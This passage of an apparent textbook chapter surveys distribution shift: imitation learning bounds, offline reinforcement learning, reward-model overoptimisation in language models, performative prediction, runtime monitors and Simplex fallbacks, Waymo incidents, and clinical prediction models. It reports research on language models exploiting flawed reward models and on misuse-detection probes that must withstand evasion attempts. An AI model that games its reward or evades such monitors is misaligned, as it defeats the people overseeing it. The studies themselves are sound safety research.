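The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Suppose the policy errs in a share ε of those states, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the chance of a first mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After that, it may be in states that the expert never showed, where it could pay the full cost at every remaining step, or at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

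Tε · T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10. Doubling the task length quadruples the limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this shift by collecting training data in the states the learner itself reaches. First, an expert demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a policy on the demonstrations. They then let that policy act while the expert labels each state it visits with the correct action. They add the labeled states to the old data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

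To see why this helps, let ε be the error rate on the learner's own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Increasing t by one changes a single action, which adds at most u with a probability that averages ε over the steps. Going from t = 0 to t = T therefore adds at most

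uTε.

If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, the limit for the example is 0.2 instead of 10. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The error rate may also be higher than in behaviour cloning, because the learner's states are more varied than the expert's.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policy learned to get free because its training data included examples of being stuck.

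### When demonstrations are enough

DAgger needs an expert who can label thousands of unfamiliar states, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do as well as DAgger when the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's policy, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and training minimises the logarithmic loss (log loss) on the expert's actions.

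The log loss summed over a demonstration measures how well the policy reproduces the whole sequence. With n demonstrations and a class of |Π| policies, the chance of any mistake during a task is at most about log|Π|/n, however long the task is. A mistake still adds at most T to the total cost, so the extra cost grows with T rather than T². The older bound of T²ε still holds, but ε now shrinks as 1/T. For example, if the chance of a mistake over 100 steps is 1%, ε is about 0.0001 and T²ε is about 1.

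Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert for more labels cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse. The kart experiment probably fell outside these conditions, because its linear controller could hardly represent a human's steering. Experts who act with some randomness are harder to imitate, and the loss can again grow as T² unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

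The argument also depends on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. A learner can match a button press exactly, but it can only come close to a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances on its own.

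For example, suppose a robot's deviation x from its path changes to 0.9x + u after a command u, so that any deviation fades if the robot does nothing. The expert stays exactly on the path with u = 0. A learner fits u = 0.001 + 0.2x, which is off by only 0.001 on the expert's data, because x is always 0 there. When the learner controls the robot, the deviation changes to 1.1x + 0.001 at each step and, starting from 0, reaches 1.16 after 50 steps. With a slope of 0 instead of 0.2, it would never exceed 0.01, but the expert's data contain no information about the slope.

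Here a cautious learner could choose a slope of 0. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this option with two possible systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate neither expert. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

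The proof covers smooth policies that react to the current state at every step, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It describes the worst case, so it does not contradict the good results on the walking robot. It also does not cover action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions before looking at the state again. Within a chunk, the robot cannot amplify its own deviations by reacting to them, and a stable system damps them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth in stable systems. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a low-level controller already keeps the arm near each commanded position.

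If the system may be unstable, no learning method can prevent exponential growth using ordinary demonstrations alone, so the demonstrations must cover more states. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and record what the expert meant to do. In the example, this would produce data with x ≠ 0 and so reveal the right slope. The noise can have the same strength in every direction, and nobody needs to consult the expert again after training. On a simulated running robot, the method worked about as well as repeated labelling. Disturbing the expert is harder to justify on a real road, where a large enough disturbance could cause a crash.

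### Learning from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the policy that produced the data, without any new trials. It estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it, and chooses the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be an overestimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5 on average. Estimates for earlier states are calculated from the highest estimates for later ones, so the bias accumulates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try the overrated action, receive less reward than estimated, and correct the estimate. It can't do this offline because the dataset is fixed.

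Pessimistic methods rank actions by a lower limit on their value, such as the estimated value minus βσ, where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 5 with σ = 0.2, and action B, which the data rarely contain, has 6 with σ = 2. With β = 1, the lower limits are 4.8 and 4, so the method chooses A.

If every true value lies within βσ of its estimate, the chosen action, which has the highest lower limit, is worth at least that limit. The loss compared with any action a is therefore at most 2βσ(a). Large errors on rarely tried actions do no harm if the margins cover them. But the method may pass over an excellent action that is rare in the data, and the margins can be too small in unfamiliar states.

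One can also limit the policy to states and actions that are common in the data. A simple rule forbids any action whose density in the data is below a threshold but, as with barrier conditions, obeying the rule now may leave no permitted action later. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone that flies straight until it is too close to a tree to turn.

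Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, instead calculate the highest density that the system can stay above for its whole future. Write P(s, a) for the density of action a in state s, and s′ for the next state. This guaranteed density D satisfies

D(s, a) = min{ P(s, a), max over a′ of D(s′, a′) }.

A computer starts with D = P and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. (The published version uses −log D, so that lower values are better, as with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove stability.) Suppose one action has a density of 0.3 but leads to states where no action has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of 0.2 and leads to states where 0.2 can be maintained. A one-step threshold of 0.1 allows both. Their guaranteed densities are 0.01 and 0.2, so the same threshold on D allows only the second. After any action that the threshold on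 D allows, at least one allowed action remains.

Planning further ahead with the one-step rule does not solve the problem. For every planning horizon, Kang and colleagues constructed a case in which the rule leads to almost unknown states just beyond that horizon, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data. In practice, engineers must learn D from the same data, so it can be wrong too, and the guarantee weakens as these errors grow.

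In tests on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and simulated control of blood glucose, a planner limited by D earned more reward than planners limited by density alone or by disagreement between several models. The comparison used the best threshold for each method, which engineers would not know beforehand. The hopping robot fell over when the threshold was low and stood still when it was very high. Staying close to the data works in these tasks because the data contain few failures, but it does not guarantee safety in general.

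### Language models and learned rewards

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training makes the answers less like those that people compared, so the reward model may be wrong about them. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may also give high scores to answers that are too long.

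Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and measured the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models. The gain in gold score closely followed

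d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, while the measured reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model explain only part of this. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, half of any measured gain is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The observed fall in true quality requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

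Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalising the KL divergence during training, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not prevent it.

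Developers must therefore decide how far to let the language model move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from the number of comparisons M. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

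σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N Gaussian draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). Increasing K beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no more true reward but raises the risk of over-optimisation. Each doubling of the data raises this threshold by only about 0.7. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by 37%.

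Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest models. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model, so we do not yet know whether the rule holds in real training with human judges. They also found each peak using the gold score, which developers do not have.

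Pessimism can also help here. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier proofs that optimising an ordinary reward estimate can fail where optimising a pessimistic one succeeds, if the comparisons cover good answers. They also cite experiments with ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. This is plausible because models trained on similar data can share mistakes, which makes their agreement misleading.

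### Predictions that change the outcome

Optimising a language model changes its answers, but not what people think of a given answer. A forecast, however, can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when engineers respond to the resulting shift by retraining.

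Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and acting on it makes the average outcome 10 + 0.5θ. Retraining sets the next prediction to that average. If the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20, where the prediction equals the average outcome it causes. If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, they are 10, 22 and 36.4, and they grow without limit.

The general condition uses three constants. The influence ε is the greatest Wasserstein distance that the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upward everywhere with a strength of at least γ (strong convexity), and its gradient may change by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable model if

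ε < γ/β.

For squared error in the example, γ = β, so the condition is ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail if any of the three requirements is missing. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same condition.

Retraining can still converge under stronger influence if engineers regularise the model. In the example with factor 1.2, a penalty that divides each new prediction by 1.5 changes the rule to 6.7 + 0.8θ, which settles at 33. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved more generally that if part of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. The size of the prediction can still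 be far off, as in the example, where the prediction settles at 33 but the independent part is 10.

A stable model can have a higher error than another model, because a model can also lower its error by making outcomes more predictable. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, two groups have outcome probabilities of ½ ± (μ + εθ), and the model predicts ½ ± θ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these values of θ are 0.25 and 0.33. The more accurate model moves the groups' outcome probabilities further apart, which may be bad for the people in those groups.

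### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe such a danger in medicine. In their hypothetical case, a hospital wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in end-stage cancer, and reserves it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner, just as the model predicted.

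Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. Of these, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without it. Of the other patients, 70% survive either way. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The table compares this case with one in which a model identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can treat them. Half the patients there have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk, and treatment cuts the 40% risk to 20%.

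| Use of the model | Deaths or heart attacks before | After | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor outlook | 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Treat patients at high risk of a heart attack | 25% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The harmful model seems to improve and the helpful one seems to get worse, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases are possible without unusual assumptions about the treatment, and found them in simulations with moderate treatment effects. They assumed two groups of patients and an earlier rule that treated everyone or no one. They did not document a hospital where this happened.

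A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. But the check would not show whether the change is good or bad, and a model that stays calibrated in every group after deployment has not changed any outcomes. Retraining would make matters worse. The new model would correctly predict 30%, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and the next round of data would match the prediction. The model would be stable and well calibrated while patients continued to die for lack of an effective treatment.

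## Recognising unfamiliar situations and falling back

No training method covers every shift, so many systems also monitor the predictor while it runs. The monitor scores how unfamiliar the current situation is, and when the score passes a threshold, a fallback takes over. This works only if the score rises before the predictor's errors cause harm and the fallback is safer than carrying on.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

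The simplest score is the predictor's own confidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared how well different methods estimate confidence under shift, using images, text and advertising data. Every method's probabilities became less reliable as the shift grew. Rescaling a network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data worked well on such data but much less well under shift. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks were enough.

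An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and the score is how much their predictions disagree. Training makes the networks agree where data are plentiful and leaves them freer to differ elsewhere, though how much they differ depends on the model class. In the straight-line example, if engineers fit several lines, each to its own 100 random training points, the lines' predictions at x = 2 have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, yet every line is too low by about 2.2. Flexible networks usually disagree more than straight lines do, but they can also make the same mistakes as each other.

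A second score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Let φ be the features that a network computes for the input, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the training features. The Mahalanobis distance is given by

distance² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ),

which measures each deviation relative to the usual variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score needs only one network, but it measures unfamiliarity and not error. New wallpaper may move a robot's features far from the training data without affecting its task. If a drone's features omit height, the distance can't reveal that the drone has entered the ground effect.

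Engineers can also check whether a robot policy's successive plans agree. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. A large difference in the overlap suggests a problem, but there may be several good ways to do a task. If a policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two randomly drawn plans will pass it on different sides half the time. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore compares the distributions of possible plans.

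A policy can also be consistently wrong, like the robot models that kept reaching for an object's usual place after someone moved it. Sentinel's second check uses a vision-language model to detect from video whether the robot is making progress. Setting up both checks requires only successful runs and a description of the task. An earlier paper on Sentinel, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), reported that the two checks together detected 18% more failures than either alone.

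*ActProbe* (2026) uses a monitor that needs less computation and takes only the planned actions as input. It combines how much successive plans disagree with how large the planned motions are, and the paper reports that these two signals are enough to detect failures. The monitor may still miss a robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong place, because its plans can look normal on both measures.

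### False alarms and misses

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 in trials that will succeed and 2 in trials that will fail, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The table shows the results for 100,000 trials, of which 1,000 will fail.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
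|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 159 | 15,707 | 5% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 2,252 | 18% |
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 134 | 54% |

Most alarms are false at the two lower thresholds because failures are rare. Frequent checks add to the false alarms, and a monitor that checks ten times per second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, raises one every 100 seconds on average. Conformal prediction can set the threshold using scores from successful trials, but this limits only false alarms. Engineers also need examples of failures to limit missed failures, and the next failure may not resemble those examples.

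The best threshold depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless handover. If it is 100 times as bad, the system should hand over whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A robot arm that can pause with little disruption should therefore have a lower threshold than a car on a freeway, where a sudden stop is itself dangerous.

### When the monitor meets a shift

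A monitor is also a predictor, so it can fail under shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Google uses them to detect misuse of its Gemini models, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing kinds of probe had trouble generalising from short inputs to long ones.

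Input length can affect a probe's accuracy. Suppose the probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. A harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up 10% of a 1,000-token input but only 0.1% of a 100,000-token input, where it hardly affects the average. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 1% for the short input and 63% for the long one.

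Kramár and colleagues designed new probes that handled long inputs. The probes also needed varied training data to generalise to other changes, including conversations with several turns and deliberate attempts to evade detection. Combining the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for little computation, because the probes themselves need very little.

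### Handing over while recovery is possible

The Simplex architecture can protect a machine without measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. It combines a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple controller that they have proved safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a way to certify advanced controllers by verifying the simpler parts around them.

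The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller is guaranteed to keep the machine within its limits at all later times. Engineers shrink this set by the maximum distance the machine could move in one time step, and the module switches when the machine leaves the smaller set.

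The car from the barrier-function example, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², needs 25 m to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the module must switch when an obstacle is 27.8 m away. If it checks only once per second, it must switch much earlier, at 54.6 m.

This guarantee does not depend on the advanced controller, so it holds under any shift that affects only that controller. However, the simple controller relies on assumptions about braking and sensing. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, and no switching rule helps if the sensors miss the obstacle.

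*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching rule as the main design challenge. Its method repeatedly calculates where the car could go over a short period, and switches if those positions overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted positions. The prediction assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction, so the method could fail if that vehicle swerves suddenly.

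Later designs relax the original requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof for the simple controller with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller and retrain it during operation.

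Newer proposals still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only anticipated situations.

### When stopping causes harm

For many vehicles, the simplest fallback is to stop. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, but it can block an ambulance. This happened with Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city.

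Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. However, they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the people who answer give advice that the car's software can accept or reject, and do not drive the cars themselves.

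A backlog can form quickly when cars request help more often. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, where each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 2 requests per car per hour create 1,000 × 30 seconds, or 8.3 hours, of work every hour, enough to occupy about 8 operators. At 20 requests per car per hour, the work would occupy about 83 operators.

If the fleet has 12 operators, they can handle the normal load but answer only 1,440 requests per hour during the blackout. Each car then gets an answer about every 21 minutes. It drives for 2.5 of those minutes and stands still for more than 18. At any moment, about 440 of the 500 cars are stationary.

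Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, which is also about 12 per 500 cars. The comparison is rough, because those agents serve several cities and Waymo has not published how long a typical request takes. Staffing for the average load is risky when one event can make many cars send requests at once.

Waymo's data, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, says the count includes only stoppages of at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently counting stoppages as cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve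 cars manually at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

City staff could not quickly reach Waymo either. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, the company took responsibility for the poor communication.

Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, although Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts had initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor management of the queue could make such delays longer. For example, some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators freed them mattered.

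Smith, a law scholar, also questions whether pausing in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4, which means it must reach a safe stop without human help. Smith says a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

Waymo's remedy is to send outage information to its whole fleet so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting a human check. This eliminates many requests that have the same cause, without requiring more operators. However, it is an improvement only if the cars are reliable enough without that check.

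### When the cars carried on

Waymo's cars have also failed in the opposite way, by continuing when they should have stopped or turned away. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes two groups of incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

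According to the filing, the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first problem calls for better recognition, but the second can occur even if recognition works perfectly. Waymo's update addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update four days later.

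The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the following week.

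California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a Waymo car that seemed to try to bypass a police traffic break. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended freeway service in other states.

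On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still developing a remedy. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

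Keeping cars off freeways is a fallback applied to the whole fleet. Waymo used a similar one for floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads Waymo's cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, so a car could respond wrongly even when its monitor worked. Waymo tightened its weather limits on driving until it had a full remedy.

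School buses have been a more persistent problem. US drivers generally must stop for a bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one fault to an August 2025 software release, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on because their software wrongly treated them as blocking it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It said the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

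The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The human fallback failed when the agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

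In November 2026, the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations occurred after Waymo had reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, which can be true even if they handle a few rare situations badly.

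Public records do not establish that distribution shift caused any of these failures. In the school bus recall, Waymo blamed a change in its software, not a change in road conditions. Unfamiliar construction zones could explain why the cars failed to recognise some closures, but the software might have made the same mistakes on closures like those in its training data. To tell which, investigators would need to compare the incidents with the training data and with the cars' error rates in familiar construction zones. During the blackout, dark signals became far more common than usual, but Waymo had designed its cars to handle them, and the company said the bottleneck was the supply of human answers.

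## High-stakes decisions from records: medicine and power grids

Waymo can update its software and count the violations that follow, but hospitals and grid operators must learn mostly from records of past decisions, made for different patients, in different seasons and under different rules. A hospital cannot give patients doubtful treatments just to gather data, and a grid operator cannot black out a city to find the network's weak points.

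### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

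Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The same patient data could therefore have a different correct label, as in concept shift, so reweighting Epic's training data would not have closed the gap.

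Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. All four systems had first tuned the new model on their own records, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tuning.

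Local checks are still necessary. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Fairness at a new hospital

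A model can stay accurate at a new hospital and still become less fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of missed disease. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO and adversarial alignment closed such gaps on the Boston data with little loss of accuracy.

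Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness often did not transfer. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

Networks whose features contained less information about patients' age, sex or race were often fairer at other sites. Engineers can measure this information by training a small classifier to predict those attributes from the features, and can then use the result to choose a model without any data from the new hospital.

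### Drift and retraining

Even at a single hospital, a model can become outdated. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. When a child arrives in the emergency department, their model estimates the probability that the child will be admitted. The sum of the day's probabilities is a forecast of the number of beds needed.

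| Retraining | AUC | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The AUC doesn't reflect most of the loss in accuracy because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every probability were a quarter too low, the ranking and the AUC wouldn't change, but the hospital, which admitted about 38 children a day, would prepare only about 28 beds. Something similar happened to the model that was never retrained. Between 2019 and 2024, its AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, while its daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6.

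Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly, but a fixed schedule may react too late to a sudden change. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their monitor compares the model's recent predictions with those on its training data, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. A change in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests also triggered it, but a switch to a more sensitive heart test did not.

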